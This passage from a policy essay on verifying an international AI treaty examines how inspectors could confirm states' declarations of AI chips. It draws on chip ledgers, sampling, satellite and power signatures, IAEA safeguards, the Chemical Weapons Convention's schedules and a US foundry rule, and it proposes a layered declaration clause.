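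There are also reasons to expect avoidance. A state that stays within the text can deny any breach, and its allies may then refuse to support a response. A gap could also last much longer than the ones NVIDIA used. The US closed each of those on its own authority within a year and a half, while treaty parties might need the consent of the state using the gap. The Additional Protocol's lists have not changed since 1997, even though no state has such a veto over them. If the other parties can't amend the text, they can only tolerate the gap or threaten to leave, and they may not want to risk the whole agreement over one type of chip.

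A large undeclared stockpile could build up without the government planning it. Companies would buy chips below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, and manufacturers would supply them, as NVIDIA did for China. Other parties would see only the stockpile, and the government would have trouble proving that it had no military or strategic purpose.

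## Can verifiers tell whether a declaration is complete?

A verifier can't prove that a state has hidden nothing, but it can look where hidden hardware would probably leave traces and become more confident if it finds none. A closed list helps because the verifier can estimate how many listed chips a state should have and compare the estimate with the declaration. Very large sites are visible from outside however the treaty is worded. Neither counting chips nor observing sites from outside would reliably find a cluster of a few dozen chips. Evidence of how an operator uses a cluster has to come from inside the building.

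### How the IAEA looks for what is missing

IAEA analysts check whether a state's declarations fit everything else they know about it. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes a specialist who gathers state declarations, records of the agency's own technical cooperation projects, industry websites and trade databases such as the UN's Comtrade. She checks these sources against each other, comparing the quantities and types of goods, the dates and places of transactions, the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients, and the descriptions of nuclear facilities. For example, a country that imported reactor parts but had declared no reactor would stand out.

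Other staff study images and visit sites. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. That is about 15 images for each of the 191 states where it works, so analysts have to choose where to look.

The best time to look for undeclared activity depends on what the activity is. *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards* (Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues) divides the life of a secret enrichment plant into construction, procurement and operation. Early construction looks like any other building work in satellite images. Buying the equipment leaves more traces, and a running plant may be detectable from its power supply, heat or waste. The paper describes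 detecting extra production by a state that already makes the equipment itself as a major challenge, because there may be no foreign purchase to notice. A verifier would have the same difficulty with a state that makes its own accelerators, as China does.

Nuclear inspectors can also swab a wall and detect microscopic uranium particles years after enrichment. Chip inspectors would lack this advantage, because computing leaves no comparable trace in a hall once the operator has removed the chips.

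### What the "broader conclusion" asserts

Each year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state where it applies safeguards. The strongest, known as the broader conclusion, is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the secretariat can draw it only after completing its evaluations and finding no indication that the state diverted declared material, produced undeclared material at declared sites, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere else. If the evaluation of undeclared activities is still under way, the agency can conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. A state with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol can get only this weaker conclusion.

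The IAEA's weaker conclusion is mainly about whether a state's declaration is correct, and its broader conclusion also covers whether the declaration is complete. Even the broader conclusion means only that the agency found no warning signs, so its value depends on how thoroughly the agency looked. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the aim as "credible assurance" and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

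According to the EU (2026), the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in the report for 2025. It was still evaluating another 63 states with both agreements in force. The 2024 total was also 75. Nearly three decades after the model protocol, the agency could give this assurance for only slightly more than half of the states that had accepted it. The other 63 are not necessarily suspects, since an evaluation can take years.

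The agency found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern, but it withheld the broader conclusion because the war prevented it from verifying some declared material. In Iran, it couldn't draw any conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. An AI verifier that lost access to a large data centre would be in a similar position, because it could no longer rule out that the chips had been moved.

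### Why a shared list makes gaps visible

Comparing records works best when everyone describes the same goods in the same way. Suppose state A reports exporting 5,000 H200s to state B, and B reports importing 4,000. The verifier can see that the reports differ by 1,000 chips and ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a shipment that arrived after the reporting date.

Suppose the treaty instead covers chips intended for training advanced models. A believes the buyer will train such a model and reports 5,000 chips. B reports none, because the buyer told B's ministry that the chips are for weather forecasting. The reports don't match, yet both governments may have applied the clause honestly. If A had also believed the chips were for weather forecasting, neither state would have reported them, and verifiers would have no mismatch to investigate.

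The Additional Protocol uses only part of this method, since it requires routine reports from exporting states but not importing ones. Janssens and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because the agency evaluates one country at a time and a country's imports are the best indication of what it could build. They recommend more systematic reporting of imports. According to an abstract for *States' reporting of Annex II exports (AP) and the significance for safeguards* (2015), other information from export licensing would also help if states volunteered it.

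Trade statistics are a poor substitute for reports that use the treaty's own definitions. Customs codes don't match control lists, and some countries publish no suitable data. A customs category for servers may include both racks of H100s and ordinary web servers, so the difference between Malaysian and Chinese records of the server trade is a reason to ask questions but doesn't show how many chips are missing. For an AI agreement, it would be better if both the exporting and importing states reported every transfer by model and serial number.

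### A ledger for chips

A verifier could go beyond single shipments and calculate how many chips a state should have:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − chips scrapped or lost

If the declared stock is much lower than this, some chips are missing from the declaration. The IAEA keeps similar accounts for nuclear material.

The method suits AI chips because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories and suppliers report their production, specifications and sales to an international body. Its first step is to define which chips count. A ledger therefore needs a list of some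 kind, even if the treaty also has a catch-all clause.

The following example uses invented numbers for a state that starts with no chips and imports none. Each chip is as powerful as an H100.

| Entry | Chips | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 2,000,000 | ±20,000 (1%) |
| Exported | 800,000 | ±16,000 (2%) |
| Scrapped or lost | 200,000 | ±40,000 (20%) |
| Expected stock | 1,000,000 | ±47,500 |

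The last margin is smaller than the sum of the other three because independent errors partly cancel. It is the square root of 20,000² + 16,000² + 40,000², or about 47,500.

If the state declares 970,000 chips, the shortfall of 30,000 is within the margin, so the verifier can't tell whether the state has hidden chips or the records contain mistakes. The same is true of any shortfall up to about 47,500 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 47,500 H100s could reach the proposed limit of 10^24 training operations in about 15 hours.

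Most of this margin comes from the scrapped chips, although they are the smallest entry. A state can claim to have destroyed chips that it moved to a secret site. If inspectors witnessed every disposal and eliminated that error, the margin would fall to about 25,600.

A dishonest state could also make the errors add up instead of cancelling out. It could hide 76,000 chips by understating production and overstating exports and disposals, each by the full margin. Foreign records would limit this for a state that buys its chips abroad, but a state that makes its own chips may control most of the evidence.

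Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a 1% error would be 202,000 chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that it attributed to China but not to a specific company. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the worldwide total, though it looked only for large ones.

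They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The actual limit is probably much lower, since a million H100s in one place would need at least a gigawatt of power. The same number of chips spread across 200 sites of 5,000 each would be far harder to detect. These are outsiders' estimates. A verifier with access to manufacturers' records should do better, though the smuggling into China suggests it would still lose track of some chips.

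### Counting and sampling

If the ledger recorded serial numbers, a verifier could check whether each chip that left a factory appears in someone's declaration, instead of only comparing two totals. The verifier could then identify each missing chip and its last known owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a chain of custody in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip, which gives every company a reason to check the company it transfers chips to.

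Serial numbers are useful only if inspectors know which ones to expect. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), US export records show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are on site today. Only one class of approved foreign data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A treaty would need to require such logs from every declared site.

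Inspectors can't rely on labels alone either. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers sent the real servers to China, then put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet, test whether the equipment works and examine the stickers for tampering.

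*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, since a frontier data centre needs so many chips. A simple calculation supports this for large diversions but not for small ones. Suppose a register lists one million chips. The table shows how large a random sample inspectors would have to check for a 95% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

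| Chips missing from a register of 1,000,000 | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 60 |
| 758 (the threshold in section 744.24) | about 3,900 |
| 16 (the draft treaty's threshold) | about 171,000 |

Checking 60 chips is easy, and checking 3,900 is feasible if they aren't spread over too many sites. But detecting the theft of 16 chips would require examining about a sixth of everything on the register.

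The calculation assumes that the missing chips are on the register. Sampling can't find a chip that was never registered, but it still helps verifiers check completeness. A state that hides registered chips must either leave them out of its declaration, which will then fall short of the ledger, or claim they are still at a declared site, where inspectors may ask to see them.

Chips that predate the registry are the main weakness. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a paper on chips with built-in security mechanisms, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records and government registries. They favour a fairly low threshold for registration, because keeping the registry would cost little and the chips might turn out to be more dangerous than expected. But they warn that governments could make companies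 falsify the records.

### What shows from outside

A large cluster uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and 150 for the whole cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. On these estimates, each H100 needs 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment.

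| Cluster size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16–24 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | No |
| 758 | 0.8–1.1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | The same on a much larger scale | Yes, and difficult to hide |

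Sixteen H100s use about as much power as three home chargers for electric cars. No satellite could pick them out, and the electricity bill would look normal for a small business.

A cluster of 758 is large enough for a utility to notice, but the utility could not tell what it was. Its chillers would probably be long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that hospitals, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same equipment. A steady load of one megawatt is a slightly better clue, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also run day and night, and there may be thousands of ordinary data centres of similar size. The verifier would also need the utility's records, which a state hiding the site could withhold or alter.

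Outside evidence is even less useful for the threshold in section 744.24, because satellite images can show the building but not who rents the chips.

Cooling becomes distinctive at 10,000 H100s, because the whole facility might fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on tests of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the change in cooling equipment.

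Unlisted accelerators use power and produce heat just as listed ones do, and a hall full of them may use more power than a hall of H100s with the same total performance. A verifier can therefore look for a large aggregate of unlisted chips in the same way as for listed ones, although it can't calculate the total from the power alone because chips differ in efficiency. As newer chips do more work per watt, a cluster at a fixed threshold of 758 H100-equivalents will need less power and become harder to notice.

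A site of any size would be harder to detect if it were underground or disguised as a factory. An underwater site seems less likely. Teague and colleagues conclude that cooling and power would be manageable but that large training runs need frequent repairs by hand. The site's heat would probably be detectable only in calm, shallow water, but its construction would be easier to see because it would involve specialised shipyards and cable-laying vessels.

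### What shows only from inside

Verifying an end-use clause requires evidence of what the chips are computing. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of checking exported chips, based on their own judgement rather than test results. They think all ten are feasible within about a year. They give the top rating for effectiveness to three of the six methods for checking where chips are, including on-site inspections. Of the two methods for checking end use, they rate comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business as low, and auditing how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer as medium.

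Inspectors with regular access could use what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. The inspectors check the entries, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and then ask whether the unverified chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

A site with a thousand H100s provides 8.76 million chip-hours a year. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 8% of that total. The verifier would have to account for more than 92% of the chips' time to rule out such a run at this site, and for more if the developer could split the run across several sites.

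Running the work again would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the operator's code and data, which the paper calls "a tall order". According to the paper, measurements such as power use also probably wouldn't reliably distinguish training from other work if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. A more promising option is to restrict how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would then check cables and switches instead of the operator's account of its work.

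Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features on the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but many of the technologies don't yet exist or haven't undergone serious testing. Until they improve, a determined state could probably get around them. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but they work less well when few people know about a violation or when those people are loyal.

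### Where the verification papers disagree

The main papers agree that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives several reasons: the supply chain is narrow, hidden buildings may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods could let many small sites work as one. It recommends monitoring both chips and data centres, with the emphasis on chips.

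Researchers disagree about how far verifiers can trust chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is technically sufficient to keep them under control, because so few factories make them, and that the parties could stop production if tracking failed. The verifier would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joined the agreement. Aarne and Petrie, however, expect perfect coverage to be difficult and think it would be hard to prove that no secret government data centres exist.

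Much of this difference comes from what each paper assumes. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Tracking is mostly a technical problem if each country reports honestly on its own factories. But if a government can order a factory to keep two sets of records, the verifier needs inspectors there, and the accuracy of its ledger depends on how much access they have.

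The papers also place different weight on satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten see them as a useful first filter above 10,000 H100-equivalents, while Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement to their six layers. These views are compatible if the first applies to ordinary data centres and the second to data centres a state is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say a verifier can't rule out facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. They also warn that their 10,000 figure relies on one open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

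Sources also disagree about remote location checks. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly and think it could use security features that existing chips have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the chips would probably need better protection first, since someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. The first paper is mainly about smugglers and the second about states with large budgets, which could explain the difference. The method can't locate a chip that is switched off.

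These papers suggest that a verifier with good records and access would have a fair chance of noticing 100,000 missing chips and some chance of noticing 10,000. They give no reason to think it could rule out every undeclared group of 17 chips, which it would have to do to confirm that a declaration under the draft treaty was complete. Nobody has tried this between rival states, so even the more optimistic estimates are untested.

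### A total to check against, or grounds to ask

A catch-all clause gives the verifier no defined total to check declarations against. Manufacturers can say how many H200s they have made, but nobody can say how many pieces of hardware in the world "may be intended" for advanced AI. Without an expected number, the verifier cannot identify a shortfall or tell whether a state that declares nothing under the clause has anything to declare.

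Nuclear experience supports this objection. The Additional Protocol's lists don't cover most dual-use equipment, and Janssens and colleagues would like inspectors to pay more attention to it. But they think it unrealistic to expect every country to report all its dual-use imports, and suggest searching trade data for unusual patterns instead. They also acknowledge that inspectors can't easily tell whether a state has made or bought such items in a given period.

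According to Mead, IAEA analysts regularly monitor uranium and reactor parts, but they look at lasers, carbon fibre and some other products case by case. They can ask why a country with no aircraft industry has bought so much carbon fibre without knowing the world total. A catch-all clause could support similar questions about unlisted chips, and would oblige the state to give a relevant answer.

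Suppose inspectors visit an unexplained five-megawatt building and find 6,000 accelerators that fall just below the list's thresholds. Under a closed list, the state can truthfully say it had nothing to declare, so the inspectors have no omission to report. Under an aggregate clause that counts unlisted chips, they can add up the chips' performance on the spot and report an omission. Under an end-use clause, they can ask what the chips are for but may not be able to check the answer.

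A catch-all clause helps verifiers only after something has drawn their attention to a building, and only if the treaty lets inspectors in. Without a right of access, verifiers could ask what the building contains, but the state could answer by letter. A closed list with strong access rights might reveal more. Nobody can tell from outside whether the chips in a building are on the list, so inspectors would have a reason to enter.

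An aggregate clause with a minimum for each chip falls in between. Manufacturers could report how many chips they made above, say, 1,000 TPP, which would give the verifier a total. But many of those chips would be in gaming cards, and the records would usually end at the shop. If a country had bought 30 million cards with a TPP of 2,400 each, and the verifier lost track of only 1% of them, the missing cards would have the combined TPP of about 45,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as the margin hid in the earlier example, and shops would probably keep far worse records than this assumes.

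## How can a list and a catch-all be combined?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a catch-all ban with list-based declarations. The ban covers any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon. Routine declarations depend on lists of chemicals and fixed tonnages, which a factory manager can check without judging anyone's intent. An AI agreement could combine the two in the same way, and could add parts of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and of a US rule for chip factories.

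### A broad ban with narrower declarations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the convention's "general purpose criterion" makes any chemical intended for use as a weapon a chemical weapon, whether or not the convention lists it. The convention defines permitted purposes, which include industry, medicine and protection against chemical attack, and treats toxic chemicals held for any other purpose as weapons. It doesn't define weapons purposes separately.

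The amounts must also fit the purpose. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A state may hold it to make plastics, but a stock far larger than its plastics industry could use would count against it, even if nobody found a plan to put the phosgene in shells.

For declarations, the convention sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules. As the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with mainly military uses, while the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 also have considerable peaceful uses. The duty to declare a site begins at very different amounts:

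| Chemicals | When a state must declare the site |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A research laboratory makes 100 grams or more a year |
| Schedule 2 | A plant handles between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | A plant makes more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Unscheduled, containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | A plant makes more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical a year |
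| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | A site makes more than 200 tonnes in total a year |

The last two rows work like an aggregate-capability clause because they cover unlisted chemicals once production passes a threshold. The treaty's *Verification Annex, Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, applies them to "discrete organic chemicals", which include most carbon compounds. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower threshold because these elements are common in nerve agents and mustard gas. A plant that makes pesticides containing them may be able to switch to weapons fairly easily. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt, so a state doesn't have to declare every oil refinery.

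The entry for an unscheduled site is short. The state gives the site's name, owner, address, main activities and approximate number of relevant plants. It reports production in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and doesn't have to name the chemicals. Even this simple rule needs explanation. The British government's guidance for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), has an annex with examples of chemicals that are and aren't declarable, and of processes that don't count as production.

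Inspections of these sites are light too. The OPCW chooses sites partly at random and gives the state at least 120 hours' notice. A visit may last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and inspectors see records only if the state agrees that this would help. Inspectors check in particular that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

### Novichok before and after listing

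Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. No schedule listed Novichoks at the time, but the general purpose criterion already prohibited their use as weapons.

The gap was in the declarations. Novichoks contain phosphorus and fluorine, so a plant making more than 30 tonnes of one would have had to declare it, but an assassin needs far less. If the poison had been on Schedule 1, a research laboratory would have had to declare it starting at 100 grams, an amount 300,000 times smaller.

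On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the convention's schedules, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia made its own proposal, which also covered other chemicals. According to CBW Events (2019), which reports on the convention's meetings, Russia and Burundi each objected to one of the two proposals in April 2019, which sent both to the full conference of member states. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* says Russia changed its position after other states accepted the Russian proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus that November, in the first update to the schedules since the convention began.

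The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains what states then had to do. A state already making one of the new chemicals at an undeclared facility, and planning to continue in 2021, had to declare the facility by 2 October, giving its location and a detailed technical description. A state planning a new facility had to declare it at least 180 days before work began. States also had to report transfers of the chemicals between them. Inspectors would carry out an initial inspection of each newly declared facility. If they later found undeclared work at a declared site, they would record it and ask the state to correct its declaration. Annual declarations didn't have to cover work done before 7 June.

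In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with what appears to have been a Novichok that even the revised schedules didn't cover, although the ban applied to that agent too.

An AI agreement could separate the two duties in the same way. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and this ban can apply to any hardware, including chips not yet invented. The duty to declare could then depend only on what the chips are and their total computing power. A state that trained a banned model on chips it did not have to declare would have submitted a complete declaration but still broken the agreement. Someone would have to detect the violation, though, and a secret training run has no immediate victims, unlike the Salisbury poisoning, where people fell ill and a laboratory identified the poison.

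### Letting a state decide what else counts

UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, combined a list and a catch-all in one sentence. It required a state to get the council's approval before selling Iran anything on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, or any other item that the state determined could contribute to activities inconsistent with the deal. A working group of the deal's participants reviewed each proposed sale.

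These rules no longer apply. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring earlier UN sanctions, and they regard those sanctions as back in force since late September. Iran, Russia and China reject this but say the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, so the procurement rules have ended on either view. The earlier sanctions contain a similar clause about unlisted items.

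The word "determines" in the Iran clause gave the decision to the exporting state, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's clause leaves open who decides. Letting the exporter decide was reasonable because most exporting states had no interest in helping Iran break the deal. In a declaration of AI hardware, the same wording would let the state that owns the chips decide whether they matter, and it could decide that they don't. An AI agreement would need to give the decision to the verifier or a group of experts.

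### Presuming that a chip is on the list

The US foundry rule of January 2025 deals with a different weakness of lists. The person applying a list may not know enough about the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, often couldn't tell whether a chip met the thresholds in 3A090. Their contracts might forbid them to analyse a customer's design files, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from those files anyway. A customer could also order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

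The bureau had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. So it reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, the rule presumes that the chip is in the upper tier of 3A090 and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. ArentFox Schiff explain that there are three ways to overcome this, which are also set out in WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025):

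- A designer that the US has approved or authorised attests that the chip is below the thresholds.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and attests that the finished product has few enough transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list attests to the transistor count.

The presumption depends on facts that manufacturers can check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the bureau says the transistor count "is verifiable through communication" between the foundry and the packaging company. The original rule approved 33 designers, including NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm, and 24 packaging companies.

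In November 2026, the bureau narrowed these options. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a low transistor count no longer helps a designer that is based in, or has its ultimate parent in, China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only the option for approved and authorised designers remains. The change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting a design into chips below the transistor limit, normally 30 billion, and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

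The change also affects honest companies. A start-up in Singapore might design a chip with only five billion transistors. If the chip uses an advanced process, the foundry can no longer rely on the low transistor count to export it. The start-up has to qualify as an approved or authorised designer, or the foundry has to get a licence.

Doubts about the rule's status had already weakened it. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged the bureau to confirm that the rule was still in effect. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had made it unclear whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

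### A layered clause for AI hardware

A treaty could combine these parts in a clause like the one below, which is an invented example. A real clause would need definitions, most importantly of a shared network.

> 1. Each Party shall declare every integrated circuit with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more that a company or public body holds on its territory. The declaration shall give the model, number, owner and address.
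>
> 2. Each Party shall also list every group of integrated circuits that share a site, a network or a task and have a combined total processing performance above 250,000. The total shall include every circuit with a total processing performance of 1,000 or more, whether or not paragraph 1 covers it. The entry shall give only the addresses, the operator, the main activity and the approximate total.
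>
> 3. An integrated circuit with 30 billion or more transistors shall count as having a total processing performance of 4,800 until the Party shows that its performance is lower.
>
> 4. Each Party shall answer within 30 days any question from the Technical Body about hardware on its territory, declared or not. It shall allow a visit if the answer does not settle the matter.
>
> 5. The Technical Body may add hardware to paragraph 1 if it determines that the hardware could contribute to prohibited training. An addition shall apply to declarations due 180 days or more after it is made. If a Party objects within 90 days, the Parties shall decide by a two-thirds majority.

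Each paragraph changes its model in some way:

| Paragraph | Taken from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detailed list | The US entry 3A090 and the chemical schedules | Covers chips already installed as well as exports |
| 2. Short entry for large totals | The 200-tonne rule for chemicals and the draft treaty's chip clusters | Counts unlisted chips above a minimum |
| 3. Presumption | The US foundry rule | Treats every designer's chips alike |
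| 4. Questions and visits | Article 2.c of the Additional Protocol | Covers hardware that the state never declared |
| 5. Additions to the list | The chemical convention's amendment procedure and the Iran clause | Gives the decision to experts, subject to objection |

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website includes a research division that could do much of this work. Under *Article VIII*, the division would answer questions about which AI research the treaty restricts, and could change the definitions as conditions changed. Governments, organisations and researchers could all ask for rulings. The layered clause would extend these functions to hardware.

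Paragraph 1 refers to companies and public bodies so that a state doesn't have to search private homes for powerful gaming cards. Paragraph 3 would initially cover some ordinary products, since the processors in certain expensive laptops have more than 30 billion transistors. But a state would need to prove a processor model's performance only once, because a tested datasheet could clear every laptop with that processor, in every country.

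The clause has no end-use test, because the ban on large training runs deals with purpose. If an operator switched its chips to other work, the state might only have to correct the "main activity" in a short entry.

### Five facilities

The next table applies the clause to five imaginary facilities. The list column uses paragraph 1 alone, and the aggregate column uses paragraph 2 alone. The end-use column covers any hardware that an operator uses or intends to use to train advanced models, and it counts every model being trained as advanced.

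| Facility | List | Aggregate | End use | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s running a finished chatbot | Declare | Declare (7,920,000 TPP) | No duty | Full declaration |
| 3,000 chips of TPP 4,700, training a language model | No duty | Declare (14,100,000) | Declare | Short entry, then full declaration if the body lists the chip |
| 1,000 gaming cards of TPP 2,400 in ten halls in different cities, training one model together | No duty | Declare (2,400,000) | Declare | Short entry |
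| Weather supercomputer with 2,000 older accelerators of TPP 2,000 | No duty | Declare (4,000,000) | No duty | Short entry |
| 1,000 recommender chips that a retailer designed for itself, with no datasheet, switched to training in March | Declare if the retailer's own figure is at least 4,800 | Declare if the retailer's own figure is at least 1,000 | No duty until the retailer plans the switch | Full declaration, unless the state proves a lower figure |

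Together, the 3,000 chips are about as powerful as 890 H100s. Under the layered clause, a manufacturer can still design a chip to stay below 4,800, but its customers gain much less than they would under a list alone. They avoid reporting the model and the exact number of chips, but the verifier still learns where the chips are and roughly how powerful they are together.

The result for the gaming cards would be worse in practice than it looks. Each hall has 100 cards totalling 240,000 TPP, just under the threshold. The state has to report the cards only because they are working on the same task, and the operator could hide that as easily with a layered clause as with an end-use clause.

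The weather centre has to fill in a form every year and gains nothing from the clause. This burden comes from covering unlisted chips, and the short entry keeps it small. A closed list would exempt the centre, but also an operator that used the same 2,000 accelerators to train a model.

For the retailer's chips, the presumption matters most. Suppose each chip has 50 billion transistors and an actual TPP of 5,000. Under the list or the aggregate clause, the retailer could report a TPP of 900 and avoid declaring the chips, and the verifier would have no datasheet to check that figure against. Under paragraph 3, the retailer would have to let someone test the chips before it could leave them out. The switch in March does not change the state's duty.

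### What the layers would cost

**Reporting.** The residual layer, the short entries for hardware that the list leaves out, could easily become the largest part of the system. A chart from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) shows 574 declared sites for unscheduled chemicals in its most recent year, and about 80 for all three schedules. Most declarations therefore covered factories making ordinary products.

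Something similar could happen with AI hardware. An internet café with 105 gaming computers, each with a TPP of 2,400, would exceed the threshold of 250,000. Raising the threshold to one million would exempt any café with up to 416 of these computers. But chips totalling one million TPP could perform 10^24 training operations in about 15 months at 40% of their peak speed. An exemption for cafés and shops, like the one for hydrocarbon plants, might work better, although other operators would then have a reason to call themselves cafés.

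Governments may also not know who owns the hardware. The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked Washington for the names of NVIDIA's buyers after the November rule imposed new licence requirements. If a government needs help finding the owners of the most advanced chips, it will have more trouble finding collections of weaker chips.

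The foundry rule suggests a way to reduce the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security required foundries to report every quarter on chips from authorised designers, giving the designer, product name and quantity. It chose foundries because very few can make such chips, so a few companies could report on many more customers. Under a treaty, manufacturers could similarly report every model with a TPP of 1,000 or more and its main buyers, and governments could start their searches from those records.

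A list of sites and their computing power would show competitors how fast a company was expanding and show a rival state what to bomb or hack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their agreement could leak sensitive information. The chemical convention's broad ranges partly protect factories, but any member state can ask the OPCW for the lists of unscheduled sites.

Ranges also hide changes from the verifier. If one range ran from 250,000 to 2.5 million TPP, a cluster could grow almost tenfold without any change in its entry. If the top range began at 25 million, a site with 1,600 H100s and a site with 100,000 would have the same entry. Exact figures seen only by the verifier would be more useful, if states trusted it to keep them secret.

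The presumption raises fewer problems of this kind than it might seem to, because a state that doesn't want outsiders to test a secret chip can accept the presumption and declare the chip as if it were on the list. The declaration reveals that the chip exists and where it is, but not how it works.

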